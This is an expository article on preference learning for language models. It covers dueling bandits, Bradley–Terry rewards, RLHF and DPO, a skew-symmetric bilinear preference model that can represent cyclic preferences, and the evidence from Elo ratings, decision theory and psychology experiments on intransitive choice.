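# Learning from pairwise preferences with a bilinear model and a Nash equilibrium target

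## What does a learner see when people only compare responses?

Preference tuning adjusts a language model with human judgments of which of two answers is better. It follows pretraining on text and fine-tuning on demonstrations, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask for comparisons because grades are hard to give. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, offer the taste of food as an example: few people can put a number on it, but most can tell which of two dishes they like more. The convenience has a price. Anyone who has the grades can work out the comparisons, so comparisons arguably hold less information, as Wang, Liu and Jin point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*

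The standard model for this task is the contextual dueling bandit. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) study a recent version in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. They compute the probability that one response is preferred to another from a bilinear form in the features of both, and look for a policy that forms a Nash equilibrium when played against itself.

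### One round

Each round starts with a context x, which for a language model is a prompt. The learner (the training algorithm together with the model it adjusts) holds two policies. A policy π gives a probability distribution over responses for each context. A language model is a policy because sampling from it word by word produces any given text with some probability. The learner draws a response a from one policy and a response b from the other. A person reads both and picks one, and the learner receives a single bit, 1 for a or 0 for b. In the protocol of Lee and colleagues, the learner controls both policies, so it plays against itself.

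Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a six-year-old could understand. One response talks about light bouncing around in the air, the other about Rayleigh scattering, and the person picks the first. The learner sees only the prompt, the two responses, and a 1 to show that the person chose the first. The record doesn't include why they chose it, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they would have liked a third response more than either.

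The bit is also noisy, because another person (or the same person tomorrow) might choose differently. The preference function P(a ≻ b | x) is the probability that response a wins against b in context x. One of the two has to win, so

P(a ≻ b | x) + P(b ≻ a | x) = 1,

and a response matched against itself wins half the time. Ties change little. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, describe the usual fix of half a point to each side, which on average equals a coin toss.

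One could estimate P for a single pair by repeating the comparison many times and counting wins. In the analysis of Yue and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed to find the winner grows with the inverse square of the probability's distance from one half. A pair that splits 51 to 49 therefore needs roughly 500 times as many comparisons as a pair that splits 73 to 27. This method is impractical for language models because the same two long texts will hardly ever come up twice. The learner needs a model that can generalize from one pair to others.

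This is a bandit problem because the person judges only the pair they are shown. The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler pulls one arm and never finds out what the others would have paid. Ten candidate responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, and each round yields one noisy bit about one pair. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) contrasts ordinary bandits, including contextual ones, where the learner chooses one arm and receives a number, with dueling bandits, where it chooses two and learns only which one won. The choice of pair therefore determines what the learner can find out. Showing two responses that already look good gives the user something decent to read, while including an unusual one may uncover something better. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* describes balancing these aims both within each pair and across rounds.

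How much harm a poor response does depends on who reads it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two settings. In the first, a chatbot asks its own users to compare two answers, so customers see every poor answer. In the second, paid annotators compare the answers, and poor ones do no harm as long as the labels are informative.

The word "contextual" refers to the prompt, which the learner sees before choosing a response. The better response depends on the prompt, since a sonnet may be perfect for one and useless for the next. The learner therefore needs a policy for responding to different prompts, rather than a single winning response.

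### From search engines to language models

The problem began in web search. A search company cannot ask users for the utility of a results page, but it can mix the results of two ranking functions into one list and see which function's links users click. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) made this a learning task in which the learner repeatedly picks two ranking functions, observes a noisy winner, and tries to keep its regret low. Regret is the sum over all rounds of how strongly users would have preferred the best function to the two shown. The paper assumes that every function has a hidden value and that the difference between two values determines the probability that one function wins. Yue and colleagues, working at the same time on a finite list of options, assumed a total order among them. *Contextual Dueling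 Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) added context and dropped the assumption of a total order. Its learner looks for a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. Such a policy always exists, even when no single option beats all the others.

Meanwhile, researchers in reinforcement learning had started to use human preferences for robots and games, and later for language models. Wang and colleagues treat the dueling bandit as the special case of preference-based reinforcement learning in which an episode lasts one step, and they trace several of the field's assumptions, including the hidden utility, back to the bandit papers. Liu and colleagues then applied the bandit framing to language models, with the prompt as the context, a response as an action, and the human annotator as the environment. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) still use this framing in *AERO*, where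 they treat online preference tuning as a contextual dueling bandit with a limited budget of labels because they consider labels the main bottleneck.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most of this work gets from pairs to single responses with the Bradley–Terry model. It needs a link function, an increasing function μ that turns a score into a probability and satisfies μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1. That condition makes a score of zero an even contest, and flipping the sign of the score swaps the two sides. The usual choice is the logistic function, μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model gives each response one reward r(x, a) and sets

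P(a ≻ b | x) = μ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

A reward gap of 1 then means that people prefer the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a learner can't determine the absolute level of the rewards from comparisons.

The usual pipeline starts from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Developers sample pairs of responses from it and collect people's judgments of which is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, a), to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each judged pair adds −log μ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) to the loss. This is 0.31 when the network scores the winner 1 higher than the loser and 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 lower, so training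 pushes the winner's reward above the loser's.

The last step changes the policy itself so that it earns a high reward without drifting far from the reference:

maximize E[r(x, a)] − (1/η) · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))],

where the first average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and the second over prompts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

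KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)) = Σₐ π(a | x) · log[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)].

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the reference splits evenly between two responses and the new policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the roles of the two policies gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, which would be the same in both directions.

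The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses. Liu and colleagues note that the model had little training data on responses far from those and may be wrong about them. A larger η weakens the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, take as the target of learning:

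π⋆(a | x) ∝ π_ref(a | x) · exp(η · r(x, a)).

The optimal policy starts from the reference's probabilities and shifts them toward responses with higher reward. If the reference produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the better one gets 73% of their combined probability at η = 1 and 99.3% at η = 5.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves the same formula for the reward. The reward equals (1/η) · log[π⋆(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, but it replaces the rewards in the loss with the policy's own log ratios, so it can train the policy directly on the judged pairs without a separate reward model.

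### A fixed dataset or fresh comparisons

Everything described so far could use a single set of judgments, collected once. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) distinguishes offline from online learning by the source of the responses, which is typically a fixed policy in offline learning and may be the learner's current policy in online learning. Periodic RLHF, as Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) call it in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, falls between the two. It gathers a large batch of data, retrains from the starting model on all the data so far, and repeats.

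The argument for online training is about coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent the ones a good policy would give. If an excellent response never appears in the data, nothing in the training signal pushes the model toward it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem of Song and colleagues that methods such as DPO on a fixed dataset need data covering the whole space of responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage.

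Kim and colleagues derive how many comparisons offline and online learners need to reach an error of ε. In the worst case, any offline learner, which only has pairs from the starting policy, needs a number proportional to 1/ε². DPO that draws each new batch from its current policy needs a number proportional to log(1/ε), provided the batches are large enough. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes a hundred times as much data offline, but only about twice as much online. The online learner needs less because the first batch moves its policy somewhat closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a simple class of policies, and the offline bound uses a starting policy chosen to make learning difficult, so the gap may be a different size in practice.

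In one experiment with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Part of that gain came from selecting informative pairs, in addition to sampling fresh responses. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices, with noise added according to the Bradley–Terry model. This simulated judge has one score for each response by construction, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare when no such score underlies human preferences.

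Fresh data may also fail to help if the judge misrates the new responses. *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same external reward model as the judge. The offline run rose to roughly 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while the online run stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper's plausible explanation is a feedback loop in which the policy repeatedly produces features that the reward model overrates, and the high scores reinforce them. Kim and colleagues mention a similar danger in training repeatedly on one AI annotator.

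Online learning by itself doesn't reach every good response either. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that it is still limited by what the learner produces.

### Why one reward cannot hold a cycle

Suppose that most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Try to give each response one reward:

1. A beats B more than half the time, so r(A) > r(B).
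2. B beats C more than half the time, so r(B) > r(C), and therefore r(A) > r(C).
3. C beats A more than half the time, so r(C) > r(A), which contradicts line 2.

The same contradiction follows from any increasing link function that equals one half at zero, not just the logistic function.

Dudík and colleagues observe that a population's preferences can form such a cycle even if each member's preferences are transitive. Three people are enough. If the first ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each response wins half of its comparisons overall, so a Bradley–Terry model fit to a large, balanced set of their judgments gives all three the same reward. It predicts that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A 50% of the time, when the true rate for each is 67%. More data would reduce the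 uncertainty around the 50% estimate without correcting it.

With equal rewards, every policy then has the same expected reward, so the optimal policy is the reference policy for any η. Lee and colleagues keep the link function but replace its input, the difference of two rewards, with a score that depends on both responses together.

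## How does a bilinear form give a probability that one response is preferred?

The model that Lee and colleagues use, the generalized bilinear preference model (GBPM), starts from a list of numbers for each response. A feature map φ turns a context x and a response a into a vector φ(x, a) with d coordinates. For a language model, this vector could come from the last hidden layer once the network has processed the prompt and the response. The probability that a wins against b is

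P(a ≻ b | x) = μ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b)),

where μ is the link function and Θ is a d × d matrix. Written out, the score inside the link is the sum of Θᵢⱼ · φᵢ(x, a) · φⱼ(x, b) over all i and j. If feature 1 measures detail and feature 2 measures brevity, a positive Θ₁₂ means that detail earns points against a brief opponent. The score is "bilinear" because it is linear in the features of either response while the other stays fixed.

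The definition adds these conditions:

- Every feature vector has length at most 1.
- Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning Θᵀ = −Θ. Its diagonal is zero, and each entry above the diagonal reappears below it with the opposite sign.
- Θ has rank at most 2r, where 2r is no larger than d. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions.
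- Θ has nuclear norm at most S, where the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.
- μ is increasing and twice differentiable, with μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1. Its slope lies between κ > 0 and L_μ at every score that these features and matrices can produce. L_μ also bounds the size of its second derivative there.

The learner knows φ, μ, r and S, and has to estimate Θ.

Together, the bounds on size keep every score between −S/2 and S/2, because the singular values of a skew-symmetric matrix come in equal pairs and so the largest is at most S/2. The logistic link has slope 1/4 at a score of zero and flattens out on both sides. With S = 6 its slope stays above 0.045, but with S = 20 it can fall to 0.000045. Score differences are harder to learn where the link is flatter. Raising a score from 0 to 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to the win rate, while raising it from 3 to 3.1 adds about 0.4, which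 takes far more comparisons to detect. Lee and colleagues also allow the linear link μ(z) = 1/2 + z. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but scores must stay between −1/2 and 1/2 to give valid probabilities, which S ≤ 1 guarantees.

### What happens when the two responses swap places

Write u for the features of a and v for the features of b. The score uᵀΘv is a single number, so transposing it changes nothing:

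uᵀΘv = (uᵀΘv)ᵀ = vᵀΘᵀu = −vᵀΘu.

Swapping the responses therefore flips the sign of the score. If a has score z against b, then b has score −z against a, and

P(a ≻ b | x) + P(b ≻ a | x) = μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1.

When a response is compared with itself, its score must equal its own negative, so the score is zero. The probability that it is preferred is then μ(0) = 1/2, a tie.

A general matrix would break this rule. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, and the symmetric part would add the same amount to both responses' scores. To remove it when fitting the model, Lee and colleagues optimize an unconstrained matrix Θ′ and use (Θ′ − Θ′ᵀ)/2 as Θ.

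A language model that takes both responses in one text and outputs a verdict doesn't have this guarantee. Position affects how it processes text, so the verdict can depend on which response comes first. Developers shuffle the order during training, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the output remains highly asymmetric.

### Splitting the score into planes

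With one feature, Θ would be a single number equal to its own negative, so it would be zero and every comparison would be a tie. Expressing a preference requires at least two features, and the rank of Θ can only increase in steps of two.

For every real vector v, vᵀΘv = 0, so Θ sends v either to a vector at a right angle to it or to zero. This means no real vector can be an eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. The nonzero eigenvalues are imaginary, and since Θ is real they come in conjugate pairs iλ and −iλ, as *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes. Each pair adds two to the rank, which is why the definition uses 2r.

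Each pair of eigenvalues also belongs to a plane. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025), which brought this preference model into the theory of dueling bandits, writes Θ in the form

Θ = QΛQᵀ.

Here Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Λ has r blocks λₗ · [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the rotated coordinates, let (pₗ(a), qₗ(a)) be the position of response a in plane l. The score becomes

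φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b) = Σₗ λₗ · [pₗ(a) qₗ(b) − qₗ(a) pₗ(b)].

The bracket is the oriented area of the parallelogram whose sides are the arrows from the origin to the two responses' points in the plane. It is positive if the shorter turn from a to b is counterclockwise and negative if it is clockwise. It also equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from a to b.

In a single plane, a response beats every response less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, and its advantage is largest at a quarter turn. It ties with any response on the same line through the origin. Doubling a response's distance from the origin doubles its scores, in both wins and losses.

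With several planes, the weighted areas add up. If one plane contributes 1.0 in favor of a and another contributes 0.6 in favor of b, the total is 0.4 in favor of a, and a wins 60% of the time. Coordinates outside the r planes don't affect preferences.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes of their neural version may correspond to qualities such as helpfulness or style, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this. When two planes have equal weights, for instance, there are infinitely many ways to divide their four dimensions into two planes, all giving the same preferences.

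### Three responses in a cycle

Take d = 2 and r = 1, the smallest case. Place A, B and C on the unit circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866).

Let Θ = 3 · [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] and let μ be logistic. The score of A against B is

3 · (1 · 0.866 − 0 · (−0.5)) = 3 · sin 120° = 2.60.

B against C and C against A give the same value, because each pair is 120 degrees apart in the same direction. Since 1/(1 + e^(−2.60)) ≈ 0.93, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 93% of the time. The full preference table shows how often the response in the row beats the one in the column:

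| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| B | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| C | 93% | 7% | 50% |

A Bradley–Terry model fit to balanced data would again predict 50% for every pair, while the bilinear model predicts each pair correctly by learning one number, the weight, which is 3 here. A smaller weight moves the win rates closer to 50%. With a weight of 0.8, each win rate is 67%, which matches the cycle among the three people in the previous section.

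The features also let the model predict results for a response that nobody has compared yet. If D sits at 180 degrees, directly opposite A, the model predicts that D ties with A, loses to B 93% of the time, and beats C 93% of the time. Both rates are 93% because D is 60 degrees from B and from C, and sin 60° equals sin 120°.

Three responses in one plane form a cycle only when the triangle between them contains the origin. If they all lie strictly on one side of some line through the origin, their angles put them in order. For example, if A, B and C are moved to 0, 30 and 60 degrees and the weight stays at 3, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A beats C 93% of the time. Bradley–Terry still doesn't fit these preferences exactly, even though they contain no cycle. The first two scores are 1.5 each, so under Bradley–Terry A's score against C would have to be their sum,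 3.0, but it is 2.60.

### Bradley–Terry as a special case

The linear Bradley–Terry model gives each response the reward r(x, a) = θᵀφ(x, a), where θ is a vector of d unknown numbers. To write it as a GBPM, append a constant feature of 1 to every response and use the matrix

Θ = [[0, θ], [−θᵀ, 0]],

where the first 0 stands for a d × d block of zeros. Multiplying out gives

(φ(x, a), 1)ᵀ Θ (φ(x, b), 1) = θᵀφ(x, a) − θᵀφ(x, b) = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

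This matrix has rank 2 unless θ is zero. The longer feature vectors can have length up to √2, so we divide them by √2 to stay within the length limit and double Θ to compensate. Zhang and colleagues obtain Bradley–Terry in the same way, by giving each response a two-dimensional vector with its reward in one coordinate and a constant in the other.

The constant is necessary because without it, a response whose features are all zero would score zero against every response. In the linear Bradley–Terry model, that response would have a reward of zero and lose to any response with a positive reward.

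The constant second coordinate puts every response on a horizontal line that misses the origin. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become the points (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). As vectors, the first two span a parallelogram with oriented area 2 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 1, and the first and third span one with area 2, so the areas equal the reward gaps.

*GL-LowPopArt* turns this picture into a test of whether Bradley–Terry holds, using the sum of the scores for a against b, b against c, and c against a. If the scores are differences of rewards, the sum is always zero, because each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a single plane, the sum equals the weight times twice the oriented area of the triangle with corners a, b and c, so it is zero for every triple exactly when all the responses lie on one line. In the example with the cycle, the sum is 7.79. With more planes, Bradley–Terry holds if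 the responses lie on a line in each plane, but it can also hold when they don't, because the areas from different planes can cancel.

The same test appeared earlier in work on Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo is Bradley–Terry on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds around every triple of players sum to zero.

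For other tables, the scores can be split into a part that comes from ratings and a remainder, called the cyclic component. A player's rating is its average score against everyone in the table, including the zero against itself. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that this split is always possible and unique. For responses A, B and C at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the ratings are 1.37, 0 and −1.37. The differences between these ratings give predicted scores of 1.37 for A against B, 1.37 for B against C and 2.73 for A against C, leaving remainders of 0.13, 0.13 and −0.13. Preferences that have no cycle can therefore still have a cyclic component.

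Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, adds a bilinear term for the cyclic component:

P(a ≻ b) = μ(r(a) − r(b) + c(a)ᵀ Ω c(b)).

Each player has a rating r and a vector c with 2k coordinates, and Ω consists of k blocks [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. A GBPM with a constant feature has this form too, because the entries of Θ that involve the constant produce the rating difference and the other entries produce the second term. But multidimensional Elo learns a rating and a vector for each player from that player's games, while the GBPM computes a score for any response whose features are available.

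Balduzzi and colleagues tested the version with k = 1 on eight Go programs, seven variants of AlphaGo and one called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle. An AlphaGo variant with a value network beat one with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy variant beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value variant in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three match-ups. Multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three, giving the winners probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%. Over all eight programs, the distance between the predicted and observed tables of win rates was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for multidimensional Elo. Some improvement was expected because the larger model has two more numbers for each program.

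The planes of Θ don't correspond exactly to this split. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) builds on the plane decomposition to measure how transitive a game is, but *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* gives a game that has no cycles even though it decomposes into exactly two cyclic planes. Whether preferences cycle depends on the signs of the total scores, which can differ from the signs of the scores in a single plane, so one has to check the totals to find out whether a learned Θ predicts cycles.

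### Which preference tables the model can represent

With the right features, the GBPM can represent any finite table of preferences whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose there are K responses to one prompt. Give response i a one-hot feature vector, with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The score of i against j is then just the entry Θᵢⱼ, so we set

Θᵢⱼ = μ⁻¹(P(i ≻ j)).

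With the logistic link, each matrix entry is the log-odds of the preference, log[p/(1 − p)]. A 90% preference becomes 2.20 and a 10% preference becomes −2.20, so the matrix is skew-symmetric. The rank and norm limits must be large enough to fit the table of preferences. A preference of exactly 100% would need an infinite entry, so the Go model could only approach Zen's record of losing every game to the policy variant. The same construction works for several prompts if each combination of prompt and response has its own position.

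One-hot features show that the form is flexible, but they don't help a learner predict preferences about new responses. Each pair has its own entry, so even a thousand comparisons of A with B don't help predict whether A is preferred to C. In practice, a learner would use features that are shared between responses, which limits the preferences the model can express. Two responses with the same features must tie with each other and have the same win rate against any third response.

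Low rank further limits which preferences the model can represent. Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, C beats D 90% of the time, and every other pair is tied at 50%. One plane can't represent this. Because A ties with C and D, both must lie on the line through A and the origin, but then C and D would also tie. Two planes are enough, one for A and B and one for C and D.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar expressiveness result for their neural version. It fixes the blocks and trains a network to produce the vectors, whereas the GBPM takes the vectors as given and learns the matrix. For a finite set of responses, *GL-LowPopArt* equates its form with the low-rank preference model that Rajkumar and Agarwal introduced in 2016, in which the table of scores has low rank.

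### Features of one response or of a pair

The GBPM uses item-wise features: φ(x, a) depends on the prompt and one response. Other bandit models use a feature vector for the pair of responses. *GL-LowPopArt* compares its model with one by Wu and colleagues, in which this vector changes sign when the two responses are swapped, and the preference probability is μ of the vector's inner product with an unknown vector. Pairwise features can describe relations directly, for example whether one response corrects an error in the other. But someone has to supply features for every pair, chosen so that preferences are linear in them. *GL-LowPopArt* describes this as unrealistic and features of single responses as easier to obtain.

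A bilinear model can be rewritten as a pairwise one. Since Θⱼᵢ = −Θᵢⱼ, the score equals

Σ over i < j of Θᵢⱼ · [φᵢ(x, a) φⱼ(x, b) − φⱼ(x, a) φᵢ(x, b)].

The brackets form a pairwise feature vector with d(d − 1)/2 coordinates, and the entries of Θ above the diagonal are the unknown weights. *GL-LowPopArt* warns against using a vector with all d² coordinates, because it would contain every bracket twice with opposite signs, along with d zeros. Such vectors all lie in a subspace with fewer than half of the d² dimensions.

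Item-wise features save computation. To compare 100 responses with each other, a model that takes pairs as input has to process 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 if it checks both orders. With item-wise features, the network processes each response once, and the remaining work is multiplying short vectors.

The number of unknowns depends on the rank. A general skew-symmetric matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free entries. *GL-LowPopArt* shows that matrices of rank exactly 2r have only 2dr − (2r² + r) degrees of freedom, which is of order dr when r is small. For r = 1 the formula gives 2d − 3: it takes 2(d − 2) numbers to pick a plane in d dimensions and one more for its weight. With d = 1,000, this compares as follows:

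| Model | Free parameters at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 1,000 |
| Bilinear, one plane | 1,997 |
| Bilinear, four planes | 7,964 |
| Bilinear, any rank | 499,500 |

A bilinear form that uses only one plane has about twice as many parameters as a linear reward.

### Linear in the features or in the policies

The word "bilinear" has a second use in this field, which concerns policies. If the first player draws its response from π and the second from π′, the first wins with probability

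P(π ≻ π′ | x) = Σₐ Σ_b π(a | x) π′(b | x) P(a ≻ b | x).

The probability that policy π is preferred to policy π′ is linear in each policy when the other is fixed. This holds for any preference function P, including a table or the output of a neural network. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines preferences between policies this way without assuming a formula for P.

In the GBPM, by contrast, the score inside the link is linear in each response's features, but the link itself is nonlinear. In the cyclic example, if the first player answers with A half the time and B half the time, and the opponent always answers with B, the correct win rate is 72%, the average of 93% and 50%. Averaging the features of A and B first would give a score of 1.30 and a win rate of 79%. The two calculations are guaranteed to agree only if the link is linear.

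Bilinearity in probability distributions goes back to the theory of choice under risk. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes just as policies are distributions over responses. In his skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility theory, a person prefers lottery p to lottery q when

f(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ f(i, j) > 0,

where f(i, j) = −f(j, i) measures how strongly the person prefers outcome i to outcome j. Fishburn credits Kreweras with first describing this form in 1961. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* attributes the proof that suitable preferences have such a representation to Fishburn's work of 1982, and points out that linearity in p is enough, because skew-symmetry then implies linearity in q.

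If f(i, j) is the difference of two utilities, u(i) − u(j), the formula reduces to comparing expected utilities, much as the GBPM reduces to Bradley–Terry. If f(a, b) is P(a ≻ b | x) − 1/2, one policy is preferred to another exactly when it beats the other more than half the time. SSB theory uses only the sign of f, so multiplying f by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences. The scale matters in the GBPM because the link function turns the value of f into a probability. For example, weights of 3 and 0.8 give the same cycle, but with preference probabilities of 93% and 67%.

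The 1984 paper *SSB utility theory* drops the transitivity and independence axioms of expected utility but keeps continuity, convexity and monotonicity. Independence requires that a preference between two options still hold when both are mixed with the same third option. The cyclic example violates independence because A beats B 93% of the time, but a policy that answers with A or C equally often wins only 39% of the time against one that answers with B or C equally often. Mixing in C helps B's side more, since C loses to B and beats A.

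Fishburn thought that reasonable people could have cyclic preferences. One of his examples has four equally likely states of the world and four bets, each of which pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000 in a different arrangement:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Bet 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Bet 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
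| Bet 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Bet 1 pays more than bet 2 in three of the four states, and the same is true of bet 2 against bet 3, bet 3 against bet 4, and bet 4 against bet 1. Someone who prefers whichever bet usually pays more will therefore have cyclic preferences. The four bets are identical as lotteries, so Fishburn needs a related formula to distinguish them. It applies a skew-symmetric function to the two prizes in each state and averages the results over the states. Lavalle and Fishburn (1987) report that requiring transitivity reduces this state-by-state version to expected utility.

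Before the GBPM, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues had also used the theory to compare policies in decision problems with several steps, in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*. They analyzed the search for the best policy as a game, and the policy their algorithm finds may have to randomize.

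## Do real preferences need more than a reward score?

A single reward per response rules out cycles and forces the strengths of preferences to add up. The bilinear form lifts both restrictions, but this only helps if people, or the language models that often judge in their place, have preferences that don't fit a reward. Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1950s about whether people have such preferences.

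### Looking for a cycle in one person

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, because a utility requires transitivity. Transitivity is hard to test because people don't always choose the same way when they face the same pair twice, so one cycle of choices may be an accident. Researchers usually repeat each comparison and look at majorities. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if anyone who usually chooses x over y and y over z also usually chooses x over z. Bradley–Terry implies this condition. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wrote that several earlier experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of it.

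Tversky set out to produce a preference cycle, starting from a rule that sounds sensible. An employer choosing between two candidates hires the one with the higher IQ, unless the difference is 3 points or less. The employer treats a difference that small as measurement error and hires the more experienced candidate. Suppose there are three candidates, each with an IQ 2 points higher and slightly less experience than the one before. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but prefers the third to the first because their IQs differ by 4 points.

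Tversky's experiment used five gambles, from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). Each card showed the payoff as a number and the chance as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected people to choose the higher payoff when comparing neighboring gambles, but the better odds when comparing a with e. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who leaned toward this pattern, and had each choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks.

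The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of the first four results add up, so the participant should have chosen a over e 99.7% of the time instead of 15%. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test.

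These are large effects, but Tversky was asking whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. The effects also depended on how far apart the gambles were in probability. Of 36 new students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original set, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps.

### Changing tastes and pooled voters

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) is the main challenge to this work. It reports that Iverson and Falmagne redid Tversky's test in 1985 with the correct statistical distribution, and only one of the violations remained significant. A Bayesian reanalysis from 2005 favored Tversky again, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out the explanation they consider most plausible, that people have a consistent ranking at every moment but that ranking can change.

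One person whose circumstances change can produce the same preference data as three people who disagree. In the paper's example, a student proposes two meeting places and a professor picks the closer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her three rankings of the places by distance match those of the three voters in the first section. Over many meetings, her choices therefore form the same cycle, although she is consistent on any given day.

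There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaging over any mixture of rankings therefore gives

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

The three voters' preferences add up to exactly 2, with two-thirds for each pair. The cycle in the previous section, with 93% for each pair, adds up to 2.79, so no mixture of consistent people or moods could produce it. The limit can also reveal inconsistency when the majority choices don't form a cycle. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70% reaches 2.1, because they choose C over A the other 30% of the time.

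Tversky's first participant also exceeded the limit, choosing a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, for a total of 2.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, the participant's violations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in just one of the eight participants, all of whom Tversky had selected because they seemed prone to cycles.

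They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two further sets. Of the 54 data sets, two broke the limit significantly, and both came from the same student. They also reanalyzed 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants, including May's. Four showed significant violations, about the number expected by chance at the 5% level. In simulations, their test detected 77% of 1,000 randomly drawn violations. Violations close to the limit would be harder to detect, so the test could have missed a weak tendency toward cycles.

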